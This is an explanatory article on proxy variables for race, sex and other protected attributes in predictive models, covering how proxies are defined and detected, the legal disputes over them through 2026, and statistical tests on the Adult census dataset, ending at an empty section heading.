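# Proxy variables for protected attributes: how they are identified, and whether strong correlation is enough to exclude a feature

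## Why removing race, sex or age from a model does not remove the information

In discussions of discrimination, a proxy variable is information about a person that stands in for a characteristic such as race, sex or age. A postcode can indicate race where neighbourhoods are segregated, a first name usually indicates sex, and the year someone left school indicates their age to within a year or two. Many banks, employers, courts and benefit agencies keep race and sex out of the statistical models they use to help make decisions about people, either because the law requires it or because it seems an obvious precaution, but proxies can leave that information in the model. Builders and regulators of these models disagree about which of the remaining variables count as proxies and which a model may use.

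A predictive model of this kind starts from records of past cases. Each record holds features, which are what an organisation knows about the person when it decides (income, credit history, address), and a target, which is the outcome it wants to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. In training, a computer program searches for the combination of features that best predicts the target in those records. The organisation then applies that combination to new people whose outcome isn't yet known.

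A protected attribute is a personal characteristic whose use in decisions the law restricts. In the United States, these include race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, though the list varies by statute, according to the Stanford MS&E 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. The European Convention on Human Rights also names language, birth and "other status". In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn against assuming that a dataset splits cleanly into sensitive and neutral features, because one can often predict the protected attribute quite accurately from enough neutral-looking features.

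### Direct and indirect discrimination

A bank that charges women more because they are women discriminates directly, which US lawyers call disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in the US, is harder to see because the rule doesn't mention a protected attribute. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, quotes the European Union's definition of it as an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that puts people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Indirect discrimination can be proved without showing that the organisation intended it.

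In Europe, an organisation can defend such a rule by showing an objective justification, meaning that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The equivalent defence for US employers is business necessity. Barocas and Selbst (2015) set out the sequence for the federal employment regulator in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*. The complainant first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer then responds that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The complainant can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the same need with less discriminatory effect.

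A model that relies on postcodes would normally count as indirect discrimination. But a prejudiced lender could deliberately use postcodes to exclude a racial group without recording race. Barocas and Selbst thought such masking was technically possible but less of a concern, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a bigoted employer gains little from expensive efforts to hide it. They expected unintended discrimination to be much more common and easier to overlook.

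### Leaving the attribute out

The simplest precaution is to delete the protected attribute from the model's inputs, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. It is easy to check, because an inspector only has to read the list of features. US consumer lenders have to do it, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars them from using protected attributes as inputs to a scoring model.

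Deleting a protected attribute from a model does not remove the information if other features also carry it, which is known as redundant encoding. Sometimes one feature is enough to reveal the attribute, but often it takes a combination, which can reveal what the individual features do not. For example, a lender might have customers in Milan and Munich, with equal numbers of women and men in each city and 100 customers named Andrea in each. Neither the postcode nor the name would reveal a customer's sex on its own, because both cities have an even split and Andrea is a man's name in Italian and a woman's name in German. Together, they would reveal the sex of nearly all 200 Andreas, but an auditor who checked each feature separately would pass both.

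Many features that are each weakly correlated with a protected attribute can together reveal it. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history. Visits to Pinterest had a small correlation with being female, far too weak to identify anyone's sex, but a browsing history contains many such hints. In an idealised case, two groups are equally large and each feature follows a bell curve in both, with the two averages a tenth of a standard deviation apart. A guess based on one feature is then right about 52% of the time. With *n* features that are independent of one another within each group, the best guess is right with probability Φ(0.05√*n*), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. That comes to 69% for a hundred features and 94% for a thousand. Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy rises more slowly and may level off well short of certainty.

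A model may use the hidden information without being told to, because training adjusts the model to reduce prediction error. If the protected attribute helps predict the target, so does any combination of features that reconstructs it, and the model will tend to learn that combination. The textbook's example is a fictitious start-up that predicts income from DNA. The genome encodes ancestry, which correlates with income in countries such as the United States. The model would in effect sort people by ancestry, and deleting a few genetic markers would not prevent this.

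The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue that when developers remove the intuitive proxies, the model uses less intuitive ones instead. They limit this claim to cases where group membership predicts the outcome and no non-proxy variable in the data captures the reason more directly, a condition people tend to omit when they repeat the claim. For instance, an indirect measure of sex adds less to an insurer's model that already has good data on driving behaviour.

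### How much information is left

Proxy capacity is a convenient name for how well someone could recover a protected attribute from the remaining features in a dataset. Proxy use means that a particular model's outputs depend on that information. A dataset can have a high proxy capacity for sex even if a model built on it to predict something unrelated to sex does not use that information.

How well the remaining features predict a protected attribute varies widely between datasets. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measured this by training a second model to predict the attribute from everything else in the dataset. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 in Adult, a widely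 used income dataset, but race with an AUC of only 0.69 in Compas, which holds records of criminal defendants in Florida.

The same experiments show why it matters how well the remaining features predict the protected attribute. Ceccon and colleagues trained models without sex as a feature, after relabeling some high-earning women in the training data as low earners. They then measured the gap between the shares of actual high earners that the model identified among men and among women. The gap was 0.08 with the original labels, 0.21 when a fifth of the high-earning women were mislabeled, and 0.55 when all of them were. The models reproduced the bias in the labels because the other features distinguished women from men. On Compas, where race is harder to predict from the other features, the equivalent corruption produced no significant change. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the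 effect also weakened in Adult, the income dataset, when the researchers removed the features most predictive of sex one by one.

Cheng's *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings* casts doubt on the strongest version of the theory, that with enough data a model will encode race almost perfectly. The study used the health records of more than 7.7 million patients. It added detailed medical information to name and location, the standard basis for estimating unrecorded race. The additional information improved the estimates only slightly, and they still had substantial error. This is one setting, and name and location were already in the model, so the finding does not show that a lender can use addresses without also using information about race. It does mean that redundant encoding needs to be measured in each dataset rather than assumed.

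Removing a protected attribute can narrow the gap between groups in a model's predictions, even when a proxy remains. The Stanford MS&E 125 text simulates 5,000 people whose outcome depends on their ability to repay and, modestly, on their group. Each person also has a postcode-like variable that correlates with both. A model with all three variables predicts average rates 0.105 apart for the two groups, while a model with only the postcode predicts rates 0.147 apart. The text concludes that dropping the attribute widened the gap, but the second model also lacks the ability variable. Removing only the group gives a gap of roughly 0.04 under the same equations (by a linear approximation), so the postcode preserves about two fifths of the original gap. The increase to 0.147 comes mostly from using the postcode as a substitute for ability, which also brings in information about group membership.

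In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) argue for leaving protected attributes out of models. They concentrate on logistic regression, a common method that adds up a weighted score and converts it into a probability. If sex is an input, every woman's score shifts by the same amount, whatever the rest of her record. This changes the probability most when it is near 50%, where many organisations put the cut-off. A shift of 0.4 in the score can take a borderline applicant from 55% to 45%, and so from acceptance to refusal, but it barely changes the probability for someone whose chances were already poor. A small difference between groups can therefore become a large difference in decisions. Across several datasets, Höltgen and Oliver found that models without the protected attribute were almost as accurate and treated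 the groups more equally. They argue that anyone who includes sex in a model should justify doing so, but they do not claim that leaving it out is enough.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

In the same literature, "proxy" can also mean a substitute for the outcome a model is meant to predict, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Organisations use such substitutes because many of the things they care about are hard to measure. A hospital looking for the patients who most need extra care has no direct record of need, so it may predict health spending instead. If one group has poorer access to doctors, its members will spend less than equally ill people in other groups, and the model will underestimate their need. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer that wants "good" employees and uses rarely being late as the measure, which counts against people who cannot afford to live near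 the office.

In those cases, the organisation chose the wrong thing to predict, and removing features would not make spending a measure of illness. Disputes over postcodes and first languages are about proxies in the original sense, features that stand in for a protected attribute. A single system can have both problems. In the example of the falsified income records, the target was wrong, and the features made it possible for the error to affect the women.

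### The dilemma

The features that reveal group membership are often relevant to the decision, so an organisation can lose useful information by removing them. Barocas and Selbst explain this problem in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). In testimony in 2015, they described Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit. It found that the distance between home and workplace was one of its best predictors, plausibly because long commutes wear people down. But where racial groups live in different districts, distance from a given workplace can also correlate strongly with race. Evolv dropped the variable, while other companies with the same information and purpose kept it.

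Barocas and Selbst say there is "no obvious way" to decide how strong a correlation must be to cause concern, or how relevant a feature must be to justify using it anyway. US disparate impact doctrine gives limited help because it is easier to apply to bad tests than to good ones. An employer whose model predicts nothing about the job will struggle to defend it. Proxies cause trouble in models that Barocas and Selbst call "too good", which are accurate partly because the traits employers want are unequally distributed in the world.

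Removing every proxy can make a model less accurate. The tutorial *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* gives the example of occupation, which is highly gendered in many societies, and concludes that deleting every possible proxy is usually not viable, partly because several weak features can together carry the same information as one strong feature. Barocas and Selbst, quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, go further and say that the only sure way to avoid systematic disadvantage to protected groups is to make decisions about everybody less accurate. That now looks too pessimistic as a general rule. Höltgen and Oliver are among the researchers who study model multiplicity, which means that many models can fit the same data about equally well while treating groups quite differently. Where such alternatives exist, choosing a fairer one may sacrifice almost no accuracy. Whether they exist depends on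 the dataset, and searching for them does not settle whether it is legitimate to ask about commuting distance.

An organisation that tries to manage proxies faces a paradox, which Cofone describes in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*. To avoid disparate treatment, it must not consider the protected attribute, but to avoid disparate impact, it must. A lender that has never recorded race, for example, cannot easily find out whether postcode is acting as a proxy for it. Cofone proposes altering the data before training so that they carry less of the protected information, but this also requires someone to know who belongs to which group.

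Evolv and its competitors had to answer three questions, explicitly or not. The first was whether a feature counts as a proxy because of a correlation, a causal link, or the reason it helps the prediction. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree on this definition. The second was how to identify proxies, given that a combination of features can carry information that no single feature shows. The third was what to do about a proxy that may also be a good reason for the decision.

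## Three disputed examples that test what counts as a proxy

An organisation needs a definition of a proxy before it can decide what to do about proxies. Several definitions exist, and they classify some of the best-known cases differently. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, tests the main definitions on a handful of examples and finds that each gives a surprising result for at least one of them.

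Two of the examples involve companies that did not set out to discriminate. In one, the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, so the insurer leaves genetic test results out of its model. But the model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In the other, a bank trains a model to predict repayment without any data on race. The model relies on ZIP codes (US postcodes), and as a result the bank turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants.

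The remaining example is the lifetime preference that Massachusetts gave military veterans in hiring for state civil service jobs. When the US Supreme Court ruled on it in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* in 1979, the armed forces excluded women from most positions and 97.7% of veterans were men. A modern counterpart is a university that, hoping to admit more Black and Latino students, favours applicants who would be the first in their family to graduate from college.

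### Correlation with the attribute

The simplest definition of a proxy is a feature that correlates with a protected attribute. All three examples meet this definition, although first-generation status is surely a much weaker indicator of race than veteran status was of sex.

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) surveys the definitions that lawyers and computer scientists use and points out that almost any two interesting variables have some correlation. An auditor could therefore go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any feature of being a proxy.

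Requiring a strong correlation does not solve the problem. Doctors can test for a gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia and is more common in some racial groups. The result correlates with race, but there is an obvious medical reason to use it in a model that predicts who will develop the disease. Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race, however strong the correlation.

The strength of a correlation also depends on which population the auditor measures. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with a protected attribute worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. If a company sells a hiring model around the world but most of its users are in Atlanta, it is unclear which correlation matters. How much a feature reveals about a protected attribute also depends on the model's other features. The language someone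 speaks at home is a much better guide to whether they are an immigrant if the model also includes the country they live in.

One stricter version, which Tschantz attributes to Datta and colleagues, requires the feature and the attribute to predict each other. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, the room and a member's sex predict each other. The locker number also predicts sex, but sex doesn't predict the number, so the number isn't a proxy under this definition. Veteran status would fail in the same way, because nearly every veteran was a man but plenty of men had never served. That seems the wrong reason to clear the Massachusetts preference, because the preference had the same effect on women regardless of how many men also missed out.

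### Prediction through the attribute

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, ask why the feature is useful to the organisation. They define proxy discrimination as a practice with a disparate impact whose usefulness derives "at least in part" from that impact. This can happen because the organisation wants to harm a protected group, or because group membership predicts something the organisation has a legitimate interest in.

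Prince and Schwarcz's version of the Facebook example is more intricate than Hellman's. The group campaigns to make genetic testing for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers, more available to African Americans. Its members are relatively likely to have a family connection to these cancers, which is presumably why the insurer's model assigns them higher premiums. Prince and Schwarcz call membership a proxy for genetic information because it would probably no longer predict claims among people with the same genetic predisposition.

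They do not call membership a proxy for race, even though the higher prices would fall disproportionately on African Americans. If variables such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy, membership would predict claims as well among people of the same race as it does overall. A feature can therefore be a proxy for one protected attribute and only correlate with another.

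Controlling for an attribute means comparing people who share it. To see what this adds, suppose there are two features, and the target is whether someone makes an insurance claim. For each feature, 80% of people who have it belong to group S, compared with 20% of people who don't.

For Feature 1, the claim rate is 30% in S and 10% outside it, whatever the feature's value. Among people with the feature, the overall rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%. Among people without it, the overall rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. For Feature 2, the claim rate is 22% for people with the feature and 10% for people without it, both in S and outside it.

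| | Claim rate with the feature | Claim rate without it | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1, everyone | 26% | 14% | 12 points |
| Feature 1, within S | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Feature 1, outside S | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Feature 2, everyone | 22% | 10% | 12 points |
| Feature 2, within S | 22% | 10% | 12 points |
| Feature 2, outside S | 22% | 10% | 12 points |

Both features show a raw gap of 12 points, but Feature 1's gap disappears when S is held constant. Feature 1 predicts claims only because it indicates who belongs to S, just as membership in the Facebook group indicates genetic risk. Feature 2 would predict claims equally well if S did not exist.

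An auditor who knew only how strongly each feature correlates with S could not tell Feature 1 from Feature 2. Comparing the model's average predictions for the two groups would not help either. If half the population has the feature, a model that uses only that feature will predict a claim rate 7.2 points higher in S than outside it, with either feature. The auditor has to look at claim rates within each group, which requires knowing who belongs to S.

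ZIP code is harder to classify. Hellman argues that it would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race, because it also reflects wealth and income. She reads this definition as requiring that a feature predict the target *only* through the protected attribute, so she concludes that ZIP code isn't a proxy. The definition's words "at least in part" require less than that. For a third feature with the same link to S, the claim rate outside S is 16% with the feature and 10% without it, and inside S it is 26% and 20%. The raw gap is again 12 points, and controlling for S cuts it to 6. This feature is a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's wording but not under Hellman's reading.

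Their wording doesn't specify how large the part must be. It also means that whether a feature counts as a proxy depends on the rest of the model, because race may not improve predictions of repayment if a bank already has good data on income and wealth. ZIP code could then be a proxy in one bank's model and not in another's. That may be the right result, but it means nobody can list the forbidden features in advance. The US Federal Reserve has used a similar test on credit scores.

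In Tschantz's terms, Prince and Schwarcz are concerned with a model that uses a feature because the feature can reveal the attribute. He distinguishes this from a model that uses the feature because the attribute is unavailable. The two reasons usually occur together, but some training methods use every available feature that correlates with the target. A model trained this way would use the Facebook group even if it also had the genetic test results, so giving a model the protected attribute would not necessarily stop it from relying on the proxy.

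### A history of discrimination

In a definition that Hellman quotes, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls a feature a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a "causal-explanatory chain that is initiated by acts of discrimination" against the protected group. Hellman had earlier proposed a similar account and then criticised it.

ZIP code qualifies easily, because past discrimination helps explain who lives where. The veterans' preference probably qualifies too, though Hellman does not apply the definition to it. Veterans were overwhelmingly men because the armed forces had turned women away. The Facebook group probably doesn't qualify, because people with a genetic disease and their families would want to share their experiences even in a society that had always treated them well.

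Johnson does not require a proxy to correlate with the protected attribute today, and she calls the focus on correlation "a red herring". For example, lenders might have refused to serve a Black neighbourhood decades ago, leaving its housing in poor condition. A model might now give lower scores to everyone who lives there, including white newcomers. A statistical test could find no link between those scores and race, but past discrimination would still explain why the residents score lower.

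The drawback is that Johnson's definition is very broad. Hellman notes that income is a proxy for race by the same reasoning. A lender can hardly ignore income, so someone who accepts Johnson's account needs a separate rule for deciding which proxies an organisation may use.

### Intent

In *Feeney*, the Supreme Court held that the veterans' preference would count as sex discrimination only if the Massachusetts legislature had adopted it "because of" its adverse effect on women, and not merely in spite of that effect. It was not enough that the legislature knew nearly all the beneficiaries would be men. By this test, a feature is a proxy only if someone chose it for its correlation with the protected attribute.

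This excludes the insurer and the bank as well as Massachusetts. As Hellman says, it would leave almost no proxies in machine learning, because a program that searches for useful features has no intentions. A feature would count as a proxy for race only if a developer had instructed the program to find a substitute for race.

Intent can also exist without any correlation. A prejudiced employer might reject people with a certain hobby in the mistaken belief that most of them belong to a group he dislikes. Tschantz sees a reason to prohibit this, but notes that if belief is enough to make something a proxy, bigots can "think proxies into existence".

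Hellman adds that *Feeney* makes intent necessary but does not settle whether it is sufficient. This question matters for the university because it chose first-generation status partly for its correlation with race.

The table shows how the definitions apply to each example. For the two preferences, the entries under Prince and Schwarcz and under Johnson are inferences from their definitions.

| Definition | Facebook group | ZIP code in lending | Veterans' preference | First-generation preference |
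| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy, if a modest correlation is enough |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Proxy | Depends on the other data and on how "in part" is read | Not a proxy | Probably a proxy, because the university wants the racial effect |
| Johnson | Probably not a proxy | Proxy | Probably a proxy | Proxy to the extent that past discrimination explains who is first-generation |
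| Intent (*Feeney*) | Not a proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy | Disputed |

### "Proxy" as a verdict

Hellman thinks that more examples won't show which definition is correct. Each definition describes a way people use the word, and there is no independent fact about what a proxy is to check them against. She suggests that readers who consider the Facebook group are really asking whether the law should treat membership in it like a genetic test result.

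She therefore recommends concentrating on a normative sense of the word, in which calling a feature a proxy means that it should be treated as if it were the protected attribute. The organisation would then have to meet the higher standard of justification that applies to using race or sex. It might meet that standard, so the label doesn't mean that using the feature is wrong. But applying the label requires an argument, and a correlation or a vanishing gap is not enough on its own.

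What makes someone a proxy also depends on the purpose. In a club vote, a person becomes a proxy because an absent member chose them, whether or not the two have similar opinions. Hellman says that for discrimination, what counts as a proxy depends on two questions that philosophers and lawyers have not settled.

The first example concerns what it means to treat someone worse *because of* their race. Hellman imagines Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a consideration in hiring but unconsciously underrates Jamal, who is Black, and hires Jane, who is white. Jack did not discriminate if discrimination depends on the reasons he thought he had, but he did if it depends on what caused his decision. Anyone who thinks it depends on Jack's reasons has to accept the intent definition of a proxy. The causal view is compatible with all of the definitions, provided that some causal path connects the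 attribute to the decision.

The other question is why the law protects some attributes at all. Hellman argues that treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than treating them differently by the first letter of their surname. A feature should then count as a proxy if using it would carry a similar message. She applies this to a hiring model that marked down graduates of two women's colleges, and concludes that attending one of them, Wellesley, is a proxy for sex because excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. ZIP code in lending is a closer case, but the well-known racial history of refusing loans by neighbourhood makes it a plausible proxy. In her view, first-generation status is not a proxy for race, even when a university adopts it to increase racial diversity.

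Hellman offers these conclusions as an illustration and does not defend the theory behind them in the paper. Other theories lead to different conclusions. Prince and Schwarcz list several aims of anti-discrimination law, including sharing risk across society and not discouraging socially valuable behaviour. If genetic information is protected so that people can learn about their health without fearing for their insurance, then an insurer that charges members of a support group more defeats that purpose, whatever message it sends by doing so.

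Johnson would probably disagree that "proxy" is a normative label. She uses moral intuitions to find proxies, assuming that if a case "feels morally dubious", a robust explanatory connection to the protected group must be the reason. Hellman takes this as a sign that Johnson may be tracking a moral judgement. Johnson could answer that the intuitions are only evidence, and she concedes that they are fallible. Her definition refers to causes and history, which someone could investigate without deciding whether anyone acted wrongly.

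This reply is fair up to a point, since people often discover a factual pattern through a moral reaction. But it has difficulty explaining the Facebook group, which feels dubious even though it has no history of discrimination behind it. Johnson could say that intuition misleads here or that the group is a different kind of proxy, but she would need a reason beyond the history for either answer.

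*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, reaches a conclusion close to Hellman's by examining what courts and statisticians do. US courts have described geographic location and ancestry as proxies for race, but have declined to recognise proxy discrimination based on pending criminal charges or on hairstyles heavily associated with race. The article argues that no formal property explains the difference, and that judges rely on a racial common sense that they rarely justify. Developers now make the same choices, with little legal guidance, when they select data for a model.

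The article also criticises statistical methods meant to remove the effect of race from every feature, because they treat race as separate from its proxies. Officials have often used ancestry, religion and birthplace to decide a person's race, as when US courts in the 1920s considered whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was white and could become a citizen. An alternative is to ignore the features and compare the model's results for each group, but someone then has to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

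Hellman responds to the worry about how to distinguish race from its proxies by arguing that such distinctions may not matter in practice. For example, if an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, the law should treat the refusal as disability discrimination whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or part of what disability is.

The statistics are still useful. Someone who adopts Hellman's approach has to know whether race affects the decision through ZIP code, and the comparison within groups helps to distinguish Feature 1 from Feature 2. But people who agree on every number in the table could disagree about whether a court should treat Feature 2 as if it were membership of S.

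### The Attorney General's memorandum

In the United States, this dispute has extended to university admissions. After the Supreme Court ruled against race-based admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), universities began to consider neutral criteria that might preserve some racial diversity. On 29 July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi addressed such criteria in a U.S. Department of Justice memorandum to all federal agencies, *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination*.

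Bondi defined unlawful proxies as neutral criteria that an organisation intentionally uses as substitutes for explicitly considering race, sex or another protected attribute. A criterion is legally problematic if the organisation selected it because it correlates with the attribute, replicates it or serves as a substitute, or if the organisation intended to advantage or disadvantage people based on that attribute. Her examples include asking applicants for diversity statements, requiring "lived experience", and recruiting in areas chosen mainly for their racial composition.

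Under this guidance, using first-generation status as a criterion is not unlawful in itself, but a scholarship may not target first-generation students to increase participation by particular racial groups. Bondi recommended criteria such as academic merit or financial hardship, and advised organisations to document a legitimate reason for any criterion that might correlate with a protected attribute. The recommendations are not binding, but she warned that organisations could lose federal funding for the practices she listed as unlawful.

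The best argument for this position is that if a university may not favour applicants by race, it shouldn't be able to evade that rule by searching for a substitute that achieves the same result. Few people would accept a lender's defence that it considered only ZIP codes, not race, if it chose those ZIP codes to avoid Black borrowers. Supporters can also cite the Supreme Court's statement in the Harvard case that "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it."

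Opponents reply that a first-generation preference treats applicants with the same family background alike, whatever their race. It helps white first-generation students and does nothing for Black children of graduates. Bondi's test also means that two universities could have identical rules, one lawful and the other not, because their administrators hoped for different results. The test also rests on a point that legal scholars still dispute. Hellman and Sonja Starr have argued that universities may use neutral means to increase diversity, while Brian Fitzpatrick argued in 2007 that they may not.

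The objection about identical rules is weaker than it seems. Motive can also determine whether an employer's dismissal of a worker is lawful, and courts manage to decide those cases. But relying on motive gives universities a reason to keep quiet about their aims, because a university that explains them openly is easier to sue.

### What courts have decided since

Higher Ed Dive reported that in August 2025 US District Judge Stephanie Gallagher struck down a different document, the Education Department's guidance of 14 February 2025 on diversity programmes. The law firm Potomac Law, in *Federal Court Vacates U.S. Department of Education’s “End DEI” Initiatives*, read the ruling as rejecting the attempt to prohibit race-neutral diversity measures, and expected it to affect Bondi's memorandum. Another firm, HMBR, suggested more cautiously that the ruling might encourage court challenges to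 the memorandum. Gallagher ruled on procedural grounds, so her decision gives little guidance on what counts as a proxy.

A case about Philadelphia schools is more informative. The city changed its admissions policy for four selective high schools so that qualified applicants from six ZIP codes were admitted automatically, while other qualified applicants entered a lottery for the remaining places. According to Legal Newsline, none of the six ZIP codes was more than 44.7% white, and the Black and Latino share of the students selected rose from 33.8% to 52%.

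Parents sued, and the trial judge, Judge Kenney, dismissed the case in 2024. He reasoned that the district had treated all qualified students within the six ZIP codes the same regardless of race, and had done the same for those outside them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The parents cited an official's statement that the preference followed an "equity lens review", but Kenney did not accept this as proof of a racial motive.

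In February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived the case, *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia*. It held that the record "supports, though it does not compel" a finding that the policy had both the purpose and the effect of racial discrimination (quoted by the law firm Rieders Travis). The parents must prove both before strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, applies. The court did not find the policy unlawful and left the facts for trial.

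According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the court's analysis of the proxy depended on the racial composition of the chosen ZIP codes, the size of the benefit and the connection with the district's stated goal of racial proportionality. Correlation was only part of the case. A university that gave first-generation applicants a small advantage might fare better in court than the Philadelphia district, which guaranteed places, although a court could still question the university's purpose.

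The parents' circumstances show how imprecise the substitute was. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sargent's daughter, who is Black, qualified for her first-choice engineering high school but did not get in. The other children in the suit whom the newspaper described were white and biracial. Nevertheless, offers to Black and Hispanic students rose significantly at most of the best-known schools, while offers to white and Asian students fell at most of them. A feature can shift the balance between groups and still disadvantage individual members of the group it favours.

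In June 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court considered first-generation status in *In re Ezra L. Totton Scholarship*. The University of Iowa had asked to change a bequest for Black science students into one for first-generation students. The donor was a Black chemist whom the University of Tennessee had refused to admit in 1939 under a segregation law. The court agreed that the racial restriction had become impracticable, but it rejected the replacement because nothing suggested that the donor had wanted to help first-generation students. It decided the case on his wishes and did not rule on whether the new criterion would be an unlawful proxy.

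These decisions do not settle whether Bondi's memorandum is valid. The Justice Department has continued to enforce a similar view, and in August 2026 it accused Duke University's law school of using "diversity" essay questions to identify applicants of preferred races, according to Fortune's *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants* (2026). This is the department's finding, not a court's.

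### One definition for exclusion and inclusion

When the number of places is fixed, a preference for one group reduces everyone else's chances. The Massachusetts law gave preference to veterans, which excluded most women. A definition of a proxy should therefore apply to features used to favor a group as well as those used to exclude one.

The federal government looks for intent when a university tries to include more Black students, and it has moved towards requiring intent when a neutral rule excludes them. In July 2026, the Education Department's civil rights office announced that it was removing several disparate impact provisions from its race discrimination regulations for recipients of federal funds. According to Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update* (2026), the office objected that such rules let demographic data alone establish a violation, which in its view pushed schools towards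 racial balancing. The drawback of requiring intent in both cases is that the bank's ZIP codes and the insurer's Facebook group both pass the test, because nobody chose them in order to discriminate.

Some defences of diversity policies are less consistent. If Judge Kenney's point about equal treatment within each ZIP code were sufficient, it would also clear a bank that refused every borrower in six mostly Black ZIP codes. Someone who calls ZIP code a proxy in lending purely because it correlates with race must say the same about its use by Philadelphia's schools. The civil rights groups that supported the school district relied on a further premise. In the Legal Defense Fund's *Civil Rights Organizations File Brief Defending Philadelphia School District’s Attempt* (2025), they described the changes as a remedy for unfair aspects of the old process that had disadvantaged many students of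 colour. That is a reason to judge the two uses differently, but it bears on whether the policy is justified, not on whether ZIP code is a proxy for race.

Hellman applies the same test to both, asking whether using the feature would demean people as using race would. She answers "plausibly" for the bank and "no" for the first-generation preference. A problem with her test is that people disagree about what a policy expresses. A rejected applicant in Philadelphia might well feel that the district had judged him by his race, and Hellman would need to explain why his interpretation is mistaken.

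Evolv stopped using commuting distance, a neutral criterion, to predict which employees would quit because of its possible racial effect. This is a difficult case for the intent test. Bondi advised organisations to examine neutral criteria for this kind of connection to race, but she also warned that intent to influence demographic representation "risks violating federal law". An employer that removed such a proxy to stop excluding Black applicants could therefore be following her advice while doing what she warned against.

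## Finding proxies in census data: what the statistical tests detect and miss

An organisation that has chosen a definition of a proxy still has to find the proxies in its data. Researchers often test their methods on Adult, a public dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, which they use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Adult records everyone's sex and race, so a researcher can delete those columns and check how well the remaining ones predict them. The remaining columns include native country and "relationship", which gives a person's position in the household, with values such as Husband, Wife and Own-child.

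In the Adult dataset, "Husband" obviously reveals a person's sex, and some countries of birth obviously indicate race, so the dataset is a useful check on the statistical methods. A method that has trouble detecting these two proxies will be unreliable on a lender's dataset with thousands of features whose meaning is less clear.

### Capacity and use

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for later tests. The researchers looked for a part of the model's calculation whose result was strongly associated with the protected attribute and causally influenced the decision. To measure that influence, they replaced the result with that of another person picked at random and estimated how often the decision changed.

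In their examples, a bank serves four ZIP codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the mostly white ZIP codes, it is using ZIP code in place of race. If it lends in one of each, perhaps because both are suburbs, the ZIP codes it uses could still reveal race, but its decisions don't depend on race.

In a version that is harder to detect, the bank accepts only keen applicants from the white ZIP codes and only lukewarm applicants from the Black ones. If half the applicants in each ZIP code are keen, approval rates are equal. An auditor who compared only approval rates would find nothing wrong, but inspecting the model would show that it separates white from Black ZIP codes before making a decision.

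Datta and colleagues also trained a decision tree, a model that works through a series of yes-or-no questions, on the Adult data without the sex column. The tree's first question was about relationship, which met both conditions because it was strongly associated with sex and had a large influence on the prediction. The 2017 software worked only on fairly simple models and needed access to their code, and a person still had to decide whether each proxy it found was acceptable.

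*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) applies the same two conditions to European law, under the names proxy capacity and proxy use. Direct discrimination in the EU does not require intent, and an organisation generally cannot defend it with an objective justification, so whether a court treats the use of a proxy as direct or indirect discrimination matters a great deal. Courts treat it as direct if the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex.

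A strong correlation is probably not enough to make a feature inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues read the case law as requiring a deterministic relationship, in which the person would not have met the criterion but for the protected characteristic. For example, a British council let people swim free once they reached the state retirement age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not. The rule made no difference to most men, but it was direct discrimination because it disadvantaged only men.

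Weerts and colleagues suggest that proxy use requires the proxy to have had a significant influence on the outcome, though it need not be the main cause. This is fairly easy to check for a single feature. An auditor can change a woman's recorded relationship from Wife to Husband, leave everything else alone and see whether the prediction changes.

Neither version of the two-part test shows why a feature helps the prediction. Feature 1 and Feature 2, the insurance variables with the same link to group S, would get the same result if a model relied on them equally, even though only Feature 1 owed its usefulness to that link.

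### The common screens

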